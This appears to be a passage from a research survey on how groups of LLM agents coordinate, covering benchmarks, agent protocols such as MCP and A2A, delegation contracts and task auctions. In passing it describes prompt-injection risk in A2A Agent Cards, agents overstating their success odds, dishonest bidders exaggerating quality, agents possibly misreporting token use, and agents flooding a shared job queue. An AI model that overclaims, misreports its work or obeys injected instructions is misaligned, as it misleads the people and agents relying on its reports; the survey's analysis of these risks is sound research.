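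On networks of 4 to 16 agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 80% of the problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 26%. Consensus was the easiest task, and eight of the ten models scored 85% or more on it. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more than half of the vertex cover problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 48% of all problems at these sizes but almost none with 100 agents. Some of this drop is due to the strict scoring, which requires every agent to be right. If each agent independently had a 97% chance of answering correctly, all 100 would be right only 5% of the time.

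The transcripts also show failures of communication. Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. Some agents settled on a strategy in their private reasoning and followed it without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them, including mistakes about the shape of the network. But they sometimes noticed that two other agents had clashing colours and helped them fix it.

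These models date from early 2025 or before. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reran the tasks with 4 to 100 agents. With 100 agents, colouring scores were between 0.81 and 0.98 on three kinds of sparse network. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier near-zero result, because the rerun used all-or-nothing scoring only for leader election and consensus.

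Agents reached consensus consistently only when each could message every other. A hundred fully connected agents agreed in three rounds, using 2.6 million tokens. On the sparse networks, they used between 5.7 and 18.3 million tokens over 11 to 19 rounds and still failed to agree. Adding links can therefore reduce total token use if it saves enough rounds.

The paper's explanation is that information can't spread through a sparse network in the time allowed. That is hard to reconcile with a limit of 2D + 1 rounds, or with the original experiment, in which several models reached consensus at least 99% of the time on small sparse networks. It seems more likely that agents didn't pass on what they had heard. Each configuration also ran only once.

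### Combining data from many agents

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data equally among 2 to 100 agents and asked every agent for an answer based on all of it. Its thirty tasks fall into three levels. Level I tasks combine partial results, as in finding the largest number. In Level II, each agent depends mainly on its neighbours in a line, as in computing running totals. In Level III, any agent's data can affect any part of the answer, as in sorting a list.

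The experiment comprised 1,620 runs with three open-weight models. On average, 37% of agents gave the right answer with DeepSeek-V3.1, 17% with GPT-OSS-120B and 8% with Qwen3-Next-80B. Liu and colleagues tested no closed models, and these three are well behind the best models of late 2026. DeepSeek's results show how quickly performance fell with group size:

| Agents with the right answer | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
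|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level I | 85.0% | 68.7% | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| Level II | 61.7% | 28.3% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| Level III | 36.2% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent, to separate the difficulty of coordinating from the difficulty of the tasks. A single GPT-OSS-120B agent with the data for two agents solved 80% of Level III tasks, compared with 41% for pairs. With the data for a hundred agents, it solved 10%, and groups of a hundred solved none. So coordination explains much of the failure in small groups, but at a hundred the tasks are nearly too hard for one agent as well. The exact gap is uncertain because the average for pairs is 62% in this comparison but 34% in the main results for the same model.

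The agents often organised their messages sensibly. When looking for the largest number, they sent nearly everything to one agent, which is the most efficient pattern. They were worse at judging when they had enough information to answer. Liu and colleagues classified the logs of roughly 300 runs. In 37% of them, at least one agent submitted its answer too early. One answered after contacting only 28 of 100 agents and gave 208 instead of 114. In 30% of runs the agents submitted different answers, and in 29% an agent received all the data but miscalculated. A run could have more than one of these faults.

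Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but reason badly about what they collect. The logs only partly support this, because agents that submitted early never had all the data. The agents also couldn't run code; their only tools were for communicating and submitting answers. Many of the miscalculations would probably disappear if agents could sort a list or compute a checksum with a short program, as coding agents routinely do.

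Full context windows were not the problem either. DeepSeek's agents used 7.5% of their 128,000-token windows on average, and the other models' agents used less than 3%. The amount agents have to read will matter more in real projects, where an agent may hold many pages of notes instead of a few hundred tokens of numbers.

### Facts that only one agent holds

Liu and colleagues tell each agent that no agent has enough information to solve the task alone. But in ordinary work, an agent may not realise that it knows something the others don't. Social psychologists study this situation with hidden-profile tasks, which *Consilience* (2026) traces to Stasser and Titus (1985). Each member of a group receives some facts that everyone shares and some that are private. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and all the facts together favour the right one, but nobody knows which of their facts are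 private.

In an example from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), four agents choose a place to shelter. They all know that West City has well-stocked hotels and lies across a bridge, and that East Town has volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Each of these facts looks much less important on its own, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the right choice is North Hill, which can still be reached by its driveway.

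Anthropic gave groups of four agents hidden-profile tasks, in which they discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of episodes with Claude Mythos 5 and in 17–36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Most models' groups did worse than a coin toss because the shared facts favored the wrong option.

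Li and colleagues found a similar gap with 15 older models on 65 tasks. Groups were right 30% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 81% of the time. The best groups, which ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%.

Private facts go unsaid partly because fewer agents can mention them. Suppose each of four agents independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact it knows. A fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. If the answer depends on four private facts, one per agent, the chance that all four come up is less than 1%. Adding agents who know only the shared facts makes those facts more likely to come up but leaves the chance for private facts unchanged.

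Agents may ignore a private fact even after it comes up. By then, several agents may have endorsed the same option, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation even though it rests on the same shared facts. Li and colleagues found that agents using weaker models often agreed on an option before the private facts had come out, while agents using the best models pointed out when information was new to them and asked for more.

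To find out whether the main problem was sharing facts or using them, Li and colleagues changed how groups communicated on 18 of the tasks:

| Correct decisions | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange before voting | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's first message includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

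When every agent had all the facts, the agents nearly always chose correctly, so the main problem was getting them to share what they knew. Simply instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information was less effective, raising accuracy from 23% to 47% on three tasks. In the structured exchange, each agent spends two rounds stating one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, it summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain.

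Encouraging disagreement helped some models and harmed others. Telling one agent in four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

In these tasks, an agent can fit everything it knows in a short message. In the shelter example, each agent has eight facts, and only one is private. An agent that has read a thousand files can't put them all in a message, and if a hundred agents tried, no agent could read all the messages. Agents in large groups therefore have to choose what to share, which most models did badly here. Larger groups may also make this harder. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though each group size had different tasks, and most sizes had only five to seven tasks.

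### Text, structured messages and shared memory

Natural language suits information that nobody planned for. An agent can report a strange error, give its confidence in the report and explain why the error matters to another agent. But the recipient has to interpret the text, and software can't easily tell whether two messages describe the same thing.

A structured message has fixed fields, such as sender, office and revenue. Ordinary code can then add up the figures, drop duplicates and list the offices that haven't reported, so q can be close to 1 for such information. But someone has to choose the fields in advance, and a form for reporting traffic might have no field for a fire behind a supply truck. The structured exchange that Li and colleagues tested avoids this problem by specifying what kinds of points agents must make but letting them write in free text.

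Weak models also make formatting mistakes. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* reports that Qwen-7B's plans broke the required format on 85% of a set of school maths problems, while those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 never did. Valid formatting is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for frontier models, although the paper measured this with plans, not messages between agents.

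For some jobs, shared memory, such as a message board or a database, removes most of the problem. For example, if every agent enters its office's revenue in a database, one query gives the total, and no language model has to read the figures.

Liu and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, in which agents could list, read, write and delete shared files. Here are the average shares of agents with the right answer for each channel:

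| Channel | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | 38.9% | 20.3% | 10.5% |
| Broadcasts | 40.4% | 14.4% | 4.5% |
| Shared files | 31.5% | 16.0% | 9.5% |

The shared files were the worst channel for DeepSeek and came second for the other two models. An agent still had to write down its data, find the other agents' files, read them and combine the contents correctly. If two agents wrote to the same file, the later version replaced the earlier one. A database with a query language would have avoided some of these failures, but the experiment shows that access to everyone's data isn't enough.

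A database also can't supply a fact that no agent recorded. In a hidden-profile task, an agent that doesn't mention its private fact in discussion may not write it down either. Making agents save everything would solve this, but then they would have to know what to search for. An agent about to recommend the tunnel has no obvious reason to search for news of a supply truck.

Stored facts also go out of date. The same *Architectural Design* paper tested the built-in memory of several popular agent frameworks and found that all of them could add entries but not revise old ones. On questions that required using a corrected fact instead of an older one, the best set-up averaged 20%. When a question also required combining several facts, no set-up reached 5%. The tests used single agents, but in a shared store an outdated entry can mislead every agent that reads it. Ordinary databases can replace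 entries and track versions, but some agent still has to notice that an entry is wrong.

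## What do agent communication protocols settle, and what do they leave open?

A team that runs all its own agents can choose any message format and change it whenever it wants. When agents come from different companies, their builders have to agree on a format beforehand. A communication protocol is such an agreement. It sets the format and order of messages so that, for example, a traveller's agent can send a booking to an airline's agent without anyone writing software for that pair. A protocol can't stop an agent from breaking the rules or from lying in correctly formatted messages.

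### The main protocols

| Protocol | What it connects | Who maintains it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | An agent and its tools or data | Agentic AI Foundation | Fifth specification, July 2026 |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | One agent and another | Agentic AI Foundation | Version 1.0, March 2026 |
| Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) | One agent and another | Formerly IBM | Part of A2A since August 2025 |
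| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Agents without a common registry | An open community project | Published specification |
| Agora | Agents that negotiate their own formats | Academic researchers | Research proposal |

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. An MCP server offers tools that an agent can call, data it can read and ready-made prompts. The agent requests a list of tools, gets a description of each, and sends a call with the necessary details. Until this year, a server on the internet had to keep track of a session with each agent. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains that under the July version each request is self-contained, so any copy of a server can answer it. This makes it easier to serve thousands of agents at once.

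Agents use A2A to delegate work to other agents. Google launched it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that the delegating agent sees a description of the other agent and the progress of the task, but not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. A program often accepts a task through A2A and uses MCP to carry it out.

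IBM's ACP served much the same purpose as A2A. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), ACP merged into A2A in August 2025, so a developer starting now would use A2A. The name still causes confusion because ACP also stands for Agent Client Protocol, an unrelated protocol that connects code editors to coding agents.

ANP does not use a central registry of agents. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, a kind of address that follows a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, and uses a cryptographic key to prove that it controls the identifier. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes two further layers above this one. In the middle layer, agents negotiate a format for their conversation. In the top layer, they find one another, read descriptions of what each can do and carry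 out tasks. An agent can use an identifier to confirm that it is dealing with the same key holder as last time, but that key holder may be dishonest, and one person can create many identifiers.

Agora takes negotiation further by letting agents choose the fields of a structured message themselves, which somebody normally has to do in advance. Suppose a restaurant's agent and a supplier's agent begin by discussing orders in ordinary language. If they expect to do this every day, they can agree on a Protocol Document that specifies the format of an order, and ordinary code can then process the messages with little computation. Each document has a unique identifier, and agents that have never interacted can reuse the document. Agora is meant to ease a three-way trade-off. Free text can express anything but takes a lot of computation to process, a fixed format takes little computation but can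 express much less, and supporting many fixed formats takes people a lot of work.

### Booking a flight over A2A

The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a short example of a client asking an agent to book a flight. Following such a booking shows how much the protocol settles. Suppose the client is an agent acting for a traveller and the other agent belongs to an airline.

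The traveller's agent first needs the airline agent's Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's name, skills, addresses and accepted forms of login. If it knows the airline's domain, it can fetch the card from a fixed location there. Otherwise it needs a catalogue of agents, and A2A has no standard one. The protocol specifies the card's fields, but the skills are claims that nobody has to test, written in free text with some tags and examples. When ten agents list flight booking on their cards, Ghumare notes, a language model or the developer's own rules must still determine which one to use.

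The airline may also sign its card. Its software puts the contents into a standard order, leaves out the signature field and signs the result with a private key. The client prepares the card the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the signed contents, including the address to which tasks are sent. But a valid signature doesn't prove that the agent has the skills the card claims, and it may not prove that the card is the airline's. The signature can specify where to download the public key, so an impostor can sign a forged card with its own key and link to the matching public key. To detect this, the client has to know already which keys belong to the airline. Reading a card is also risky because its descriptions go into the client model's context window and may contain instructions meant to hijack the model.

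Next, the two agents identify themselves. The specification requires encrypted connections in production, and the traveller's agent should check the certificate showing that the server controls the airline's domain. The traveller's agent obtains its login details outside A2A and includes them in every request, and the airline's server must check them each time. The airline's rules determine what the agent may do once it has logged in. The login shows which account is calling, but not whether the traveller has approved this purchase.

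The traveller's agent now sends its request for a flight. An agent can answer a simple request directly, but here the airline's agent creates a task with a unique ID, so that both agents can refer to it later. If the connection breaks after the airline's agent receives the request but before the traveller's agent receives the ID, sending the request again may create two bookings, because the specification allows the receiving agent to detect repeated messages but doesn't require it to. A careful traveller's agent would first ask the airline's agent for a list of existing tasks.

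A task normally goes from *submitted* to *working*. It ends as *completed*, *failed*, *canceled* or *rejected*, and after that it accepts no more messages. Two other states pause it, *input required* and *authorisation required*, and a ninth value means that the state is unknown. The client can follow the task in three ways:

- It can ask for the current state every so often, which works everywhere but is slow.
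- It can keep a connection open for live updates, which must arrive in the order in which they occurred. A client that loses the connection may miss some.
- It can give the server an address to notify. The server must try at least once, so a notification may arrive twice, or never if every attempt fails.

Neither the request nor the task has a standard field for a deadline, so a task can stay in the working state indefinitely. The client can ask the server to cancel it, but the server may not be able to.

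The airline's agent doesn't have the route, so it switches the task to *input required* and asks for the departure city and destination. The traveller's agent sends "From San Francisco to New York" with the same task ID, which connects the answer to the right task. The airline can't tell whether the traveller's agent asked the traveller or guessed.

If the airline's agent needs approval for a charge, it can switch the task to *authorisation required*. The traveller's agent may then ask its user or, if it is working for another agent, pause its own task and pass the request up the chain. Ghumare points out that entering this state doesn't authorise anything. The specification recommends sending any password or access token directly to the agent that needs it, because otherwise every agent along the chain could read it.

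Finally, the task becomes *completed*, and the airline's agent returns a booking confirmation as an artifact, A2A's term for a result. The protocol settles the artifact's format and which task it belongs to, but "completed" means only that the airline's agent reports the work as finished. The flight could be on the wrong day, or the booking might not exist. The traveller's agent would have to check the airline's reservation system to find out. Artifacts also have no standard signature field, although cards do, so the traveller's agent may find it hard to prove to others who sent a bad artifact.

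### Votes, dissent and human approval

In the flight booking, one agent asks and another does the work. Group decisions need more. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, give the example of five agents that must decide together whether a proposed computer system meets compliance rules. They drew up six requirements for decisions of this kind, based on parliamentary procedure, research on institutions and regulatory standards:

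- Membership: the protocol has ways to admit members, remove them and give them roles.
- Deliberation: members argue in a structured way, with turns, challenges and responses.
- Voting: there are rounds, a quorum and a way to turn votes into a decision.
- Preserved dissent: the record of the decision includes the minority's position.
- Human escalation: there are conditions for passing a decision to a person, and a mechanism for doing so.
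- Audit: a log that reveals tampering allows others to reconstruct the decision.

Kang and Diponegoro then checked five protocols as of June 2026: MCP, A2A, ACP, ANP and ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. None fully met any of the six requirements. They found partial support for membership in A2A, ACP and ERC-8004, for deliberation in ACP, and for audit in MCP and ERC-8004. Voting, preserved dissent and human escalation were absent from all five.

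The result for voting and dissent is convincing, at least for A2A, which has nothing resembling a ballot. The result for human escalation is less convincing. One of the A2A specification's examples of in-task authorisation is an agent that needs a person's approval before a destructive action. A2A provides a mechanism for asking but doesn't define when an agent has to use it, so "partial" seems fairer than "absent". Three of the six partial ratings are also of little use now. Two went to ACP, which by June 2026 had been part of A2A for ten months. The third went to MCP for audit, partly because its sessions kept a record of the connection, but the July version removed sessions from the core.

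Agents can already send votes through A2A as ordinary messages, but they have no common definition of what a vote does. The messages that Kang and Diponegoro sketch include a vote that stays sealed until everyone has voted. Five companies' agents could exchange text labelled "sealed vote" today, but the companies would have to agree privately on who keeps the votes sealed, who counts them and what happens if one agent never votes. Anyone can define an A2A extension with new message types and states, which could settle such questions for everybody, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed one for governance.

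### Combining protocols

Protocols also leave security problems open. Anbiaee and colleagues compared MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP in February 2026 and sorted threats into attacks on identity and access, attacks through the supply chain (such as a malicious tool), and disruptions of normal operation. From these they derived twelve risks. They rated the likelihood and impact of each while a system is being set up, used and updated, relying on judgement rather than counts of real attacks.

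Anbiaee and colleagues also measured one weakness in MCP. An agent often connects to several servers at once, and two of them may offer tools with the same name. MCP did not require a check that ties a tool to its provider, so a call could run the wrong server's tool, which could be serious if the tool sends confidential files. Their study predates the July version of MCP, which tightened the rules on authorisation.

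Combining protocols can create further problems when one relies on an assumption that another doesn't meet. For example, two agents that meet through ANP can choose Agora as their format. ANP is meant for strangers, but Agora's design assumes that agents cooperate and includes no explicit model of an attacker. An agent might verify a stranger's identifier through ANP and then adopt a Protocol Document that the stranger wrote, without knowing whether the document is safe to follow.

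The flight booking could have a similar weak point if the airline's agent uses MCP to charge the traveller through a payment service. The airline's agent checks the login of the traveller's agent, and the payment service checks the login of the airline's agent. Both checks can succeed even if the traveller never approved the charge, because the payment service receives only the airline's credentials. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a separate layer for identity and permissions, cites formal work showing that security properties can hold for each protocol and still fail when the protocols are combined. Testing A2A and MCP separately would therefore not show that the booking system is safe.

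### Should protocols do more?

Many developers would rather keep protocols thin and leave voting, trust and similar matters to higher layers. All developers have to understand and maintain every feature in the core, even if their agents do something simple, such as report the weather. The Agentic AI Foundation gives this reason for a change in MCP's July version that formalises how to add capabilities as optional extensions with their own version numbers.

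Changing a protocol's core is also disruptive. Version 1.0 of A2A changed how messages indicate their type, which broke programs written for the older format. According to Ghumare, the JavaScript software kit took four months to support the new version. Different groups also need different rules. A bank might want unanimity before its agents change a live payment system, while a research group might let any agent try any idea.

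Kang and Diponegoro also want governance in a layer above the existing protocols, but they want a common standard for that layer before every company builds its own.

An extension works only if both agents support it, which is a problem when agents haven't worked together before. A2A lets an agent mark an extension as required and refuse clients that lack it, but this leaves fewer agents to work with. Leaving voting to an extension seems acceptable, because a group can agree on one when it forms. Detecting repeated requests would be better placed in the core protocol, because almost any client that spends money needs it and can't add it without the server's help.

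Experience with older agent languages also favours modest protocols. KQML, which dates from the early 1990s, had labels for information and requests. Later that decade, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents developed FIPA-ACL, which defined each kind of message in a formal logic of beliefs and intentions. To send an "inform" message correctly, an agent had to believe the statement and intend the recipient to believe it too. But nobody could check this from outside, since a program might contain nothing that clearly counted as a belief, and its owner might not let others inspect it. Agents also needed a shared vocabulary for each subject, which took a lot of work to build. Most companies connected their systems through simpler web interfaces instead.

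Language models make formal definitions of message types less necessary, because they can usually tell from plain text whether a message is a question or a report, but they don't make an agent's beliefs any easier to check. A2A mostly avoids this problem by basing its formal rules on things both agents can observe, such as whether a task still accepts messages, so two agents can follow A2A perfectly and still misunderstand each other about what the task was.

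### Adoption and official standards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is very widely used. The MCP project reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a fourfold increase this year. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so there are far fewer users than downloads, but growth on that scale probably reflects real use.

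Published figures for A2A mostly count supporters, who may not use it much. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in April that more than 150 organisations backed the protocol and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had built it into their cloud platforms. There are some large deployments. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei has made A2A the standard connection between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps. WeChat is adopting it so that people can send messages and start calls through their phone's assistant. In these cases, one assistant passes a task to one app, which is far simpler than an open network where thousands of agents choose their own partners. Anbiaee and colleagues describe two other protocols, ANP and Agora, as only beginning to see practical use.

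None of the five protocols comes from an official standards body. MCP and A2A belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group within the Linux Foundation. The group grew from fewer than 40 members at its start in December 2025 to 247 by August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Its backers include rivals such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, so one company is less likely to change the rules to suit itself. In Axios's *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the foundation's director, Mazin Gilbert, said that an open protocol is still very different from an open standard, and that companies want every layer to be open.

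Official bodies have so far mainly contributed components that the agent protocols build on. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised the web connections and signature format that A2A uses, and the W3C standardised the identifiers in ANP. A2A's specification also contains templates for registering its data format, message headers and Agent Card location with the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, which keeps the official lists of such names. Registration prevents naming clashes with other software, but it isn't an endorsement of the protocol.

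## How can agents divide work and delegate it without a manager?

Without a manager to assign tasks, agents have to decide among themselves who does what, and an agent that delegates a task must also pass on whatever the recipient needs to do it properly. This is harder for language models because they often misjudge what they can do, and because copies of the same model tend to make the same choices.

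### Announcing a task and taking bids

The classic method, Contract Net, has four steps:

1. Announce: an agent that needs something done describes the task to the others.
2. Bid: agents that could do it reply with an offer, such as a price.
3. Award: the announcing agent picks the best offer.
4. Report: the winner does the work and returns the result.

No agent is in charge of the whole group. The agent that announces a task manages only that task, and it may be working for another agent at the same time. The agent that wins the task can also split it and announce the parts.

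Suppose an agent needs a bug fixed and three others bid. The winner gets its price only if the fix passes the tests, and it pays a $2 penalty if the fix fails. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, give the lowest price at which a bidder breaks even on average:

price = (cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

Here p is the bidder's chance of success, and the cost is what an attempt uses up whether or not it works.

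| Bidder | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.30 | 90% | $0.56 |
| B | $0.10 | 70% | $1.00 |
| C | $0.05 | 50% | $2.10 |

A wins because it seldom fails, even though its attempts cost the most. Each agent needs to judge only its own abilities, so none has to know what all three can do. If A fails, the announcing agent can offer the task to B and C.

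Now suppose C wrongly believes that it has a 95% chance of success. Its price drops to $0.16 and it wins. Half of its fixes fail, so it loses about $0.97 per task on average. Auctions tend to select agents that make this mistake, because agents that overestimate their chance of success bid less.

### Bidders that misjudge themselves

Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models to predict their own success and token use on 93 real software bugs. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each solved 80.6% of them, but Gemini's average prediction was 93% and GPT-5.2's was 63%. Gemini also expected to use about 1,800 tokens per task but used 56,000. They then turned the predictions into bids, and each model won if its bid was below a random price limit. Gemini won 85% of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5% because of how confident they were, even though they solved the same share of bugs.

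Other tests found mostly overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini agents that had just finished their tasks estimated a 77% success rate when the true rate was 22%. Barkan (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that all the models tested were overconfident, and that several became more so as they got further into a task. An overconfident agent is unlikely to hand back a job it can't finish.

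The errors differ too much between models for one fixed correction to work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that bids also reflect an agent's past success on similar tasks. Fradkin and Krishnan tried something similar by showing each model a summary of its own results on the other bugs. The average predicted chance of success rose from 73% to 81%, close to the true rate of 79%. But the gap between the bidders' simulated profits and what they would have earned with perfect knowledge stayed about the same. A good bid depends on whether the agent will succeed at that particular task, which its overall success rate doesn't show.

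*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026), an auction system unrelated to the protocol of the same name, corrects each bidder's stated confidence using data from similar tasks. With two models bidding, the system got 71.9% of 2,000 exam questions right, compared with 68.1% for the stronger model alone. A central planner split each question into steps before the bidding, so the auction may not account for all of the gain. On scientific programming, the system scored 44.4% against 44.2%, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to having learned the correction from a different kind of programming.

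It's unclear whether bidding beats a central agent that assigns the work. With the same six models as workers, Fradkin and Krishnan's market solved 23 of 50 bugs and a central router solved 27. An earlier run of the same market had solved 29, so the four-bug difference is weak evidence that the router is better. Better assignment also couldn't have helped much. With better tools, the best single model solved 37 bugs, and choosing the ideal model for every bug would have solved 42. Auctions can help more when the agents differ more, or when they belong to different owners and no router knows what each can do.

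Bidders with different owners may also lie. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated ten agents, three of which exaggerated their quality. Choosing the agent with the highest claim gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by true quality. The first result was almost guaranteed, because the exaggerators' claims were the highest in the pool. When Prakash varied the number of exaggerators, the pool size and the amount of exaggeration, trusting the claims was worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 set-ups.

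### What a delegation has to carry

Once an agent has won a task, it needs to know what it may do and how the agent that assigned it will judge the result. Prakash proposes attaching a contract to each task as structured data. One example contract asks for a summary of a quarterly report in at most 300 words, with revenue figures and no speculative projections. The agent may use at most 6,000 tokens or spend at most five cents. The table uses a version of this task to show what agent A should tell agent B, and what can go wrong if B passes part of the work to agent C.

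| Part of the delegation | What A tells B | What can go wrong between B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Summarise the report, with no speculative projections | B forgets to mention the ban on projections |
| Authority | Read the accounts folder and spend up to five cents | B shares its own login, which also opens other folders |
| Deadline | 18:00 | B gives C the same deadline and has no time left to check C's work |
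| Acceptance test | The length and revenue figures must be right | B accepts C's figures without checking them |
| Who answers for failure | B redoes the work or goes unpaid | A has no agreement with C and may not know that C exists |

Small losses add up along a chain of handovers. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving a given condition, the condition survives four handovers 81% of the time. A task with ten such conditions would keep all of them only 13% of the time. Copying the conditions word for word into every new contract would prevent most of this loss, though B still has to work out which ones apply to C's part and give C an earlier deadline.

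Authority should also shrink each time a task is delegated. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests access tokens that each holder can restrict further before passing them on. Agent A might have access to a whole drive and give B a token for one folder, and B might give C a token that only allows reading in that folder. Someone who takes over C then can't change anything with its token.

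Holding somebody accountable for a failure is harder. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example where agent A delegates a task to agent B, and B uses an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows B's request but not that the task came from A. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that after three or four handovers, no protocol can prove which person authorised which agent to take which action.

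Contracts also don't guarantee that agents will follow them. In Prakash's system, the delegating agent's software checks the budget when the result comes back. It can reject a summary that took 8,200 tokens, but the tokens have already been used, and the other agent may have misreported how many it used. The contract can limit how many times agents pass the task on, but nothing enforces that limit.

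### Google DeepMind's proposal and its critics

Tomašev and colleagues want to make delegation safe enough for open markets of agents. They prefer bidding to a central registry, which they think is unlikely to scale. In their proposal, agents would agree on monitoring, penalties and compensation for cancelled work before starting. Agents would skip these steps for very small tasks, because negotiating would cost more than the work.

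One proposed rule for splitting tasks, "contract-first decomposition", allows an agent to delegate a task only if somebody can check the result precisely. Otherwise, the agent must split the task further until each part has a suitable check, such as a software test or a formal proof.

Under one proposal, responsibility runs back along the chain of delegation. If A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C makes a mistake, A holds B responsible and B holds C responsible. B sends A a signed report on C's work, and A checks both B's own work and whether B checked C's properly. For long chains, the proposal adds "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask the person at the top for fresh authority.

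The paper reports no experiments. *AESP* (2026), which proposes a payment protocol for agents, describes the paper as conceptual and leaving implementation open. Fradkin and Krishnan list the paper among systems in which a central controller splits and assigns the work. That seems unfair because the paper argues for decentralised markets, although each delegating agent would still decide how to split its own task.

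A more serious problem with contract-first decomposition is that parts can pass their own checks and still fail when combined. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) studies this in code that agents write in parallel, where changes can merge without conflict and then fail hidden tests because one agent was working from outdated information. Someone therefore also has to check the whole, and the agents that made the parts may be poorly suited to do it.

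People also cannot always check the decisions they delegate. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes how its author had AI agents build an entire mobile app. The author could test whether each feature worked and read the agents' reasons for their technical choices, but could not verify those reasons.

It's also unclear what liability means for software, which can't pay damages itself. In an open network, the money has to come from the agent's owner or from a deposit, as Tomašev and colleagues propose. When all the agents have the same owner, being liable for a failure mostly means having to repair it.

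*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) offers a simpler rule for agents in the middle of a chain. An agent acts freely within its permitted scope, asks about borderline actions, and either refuses actions outside the scope or refers them up the chain. The more serious the action, the surer the agent must be that it is allowed. The rule depends on the agent's judgement of where its scope ends, and models that misjudge their own abilities may misjudge that too.

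### Why identical agents make the same choice

Agents often divide work without announcing tasks or bidding on them. Each agent picks whatever task looks most useful, but copies of one model with the same information tend to pick the same task.

Suppose two copies of a model have to take different tasks without exchanging messages, and each independently takes the first of two tasks with probability p. They succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If the model strongly prefers the first task, so that p is 0.95, they succeed less than 10% of the time. Reasoning for longer doesn't help if both reason in the same way. They need a way to make different choices, which computer scientists call symmetry breaking. Giving each agent its own number is enough, since agent 7 can take task 7. Random choices help less, because thirty agents choosing at random among thirty tasks leave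 about eleven tasks undone on average.

Anthropic saw agents duplicate work in an early version of its game-building experiment, in which all the agents started at the same time. Of 30 agents, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in the code repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another group of agents to each make something impressive, over half built either ray tracers, which render images, or compilers that can compile themselves, even though the agents could talk to one another.

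In a third experiment, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that sent requests for a place 30 times a second, and in one run the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Anthropic presents this as another result of agents acting alike. Similarity makes the flooding worse, but different agents might also flood a queue if each one gains by sending requests more often than the rest.

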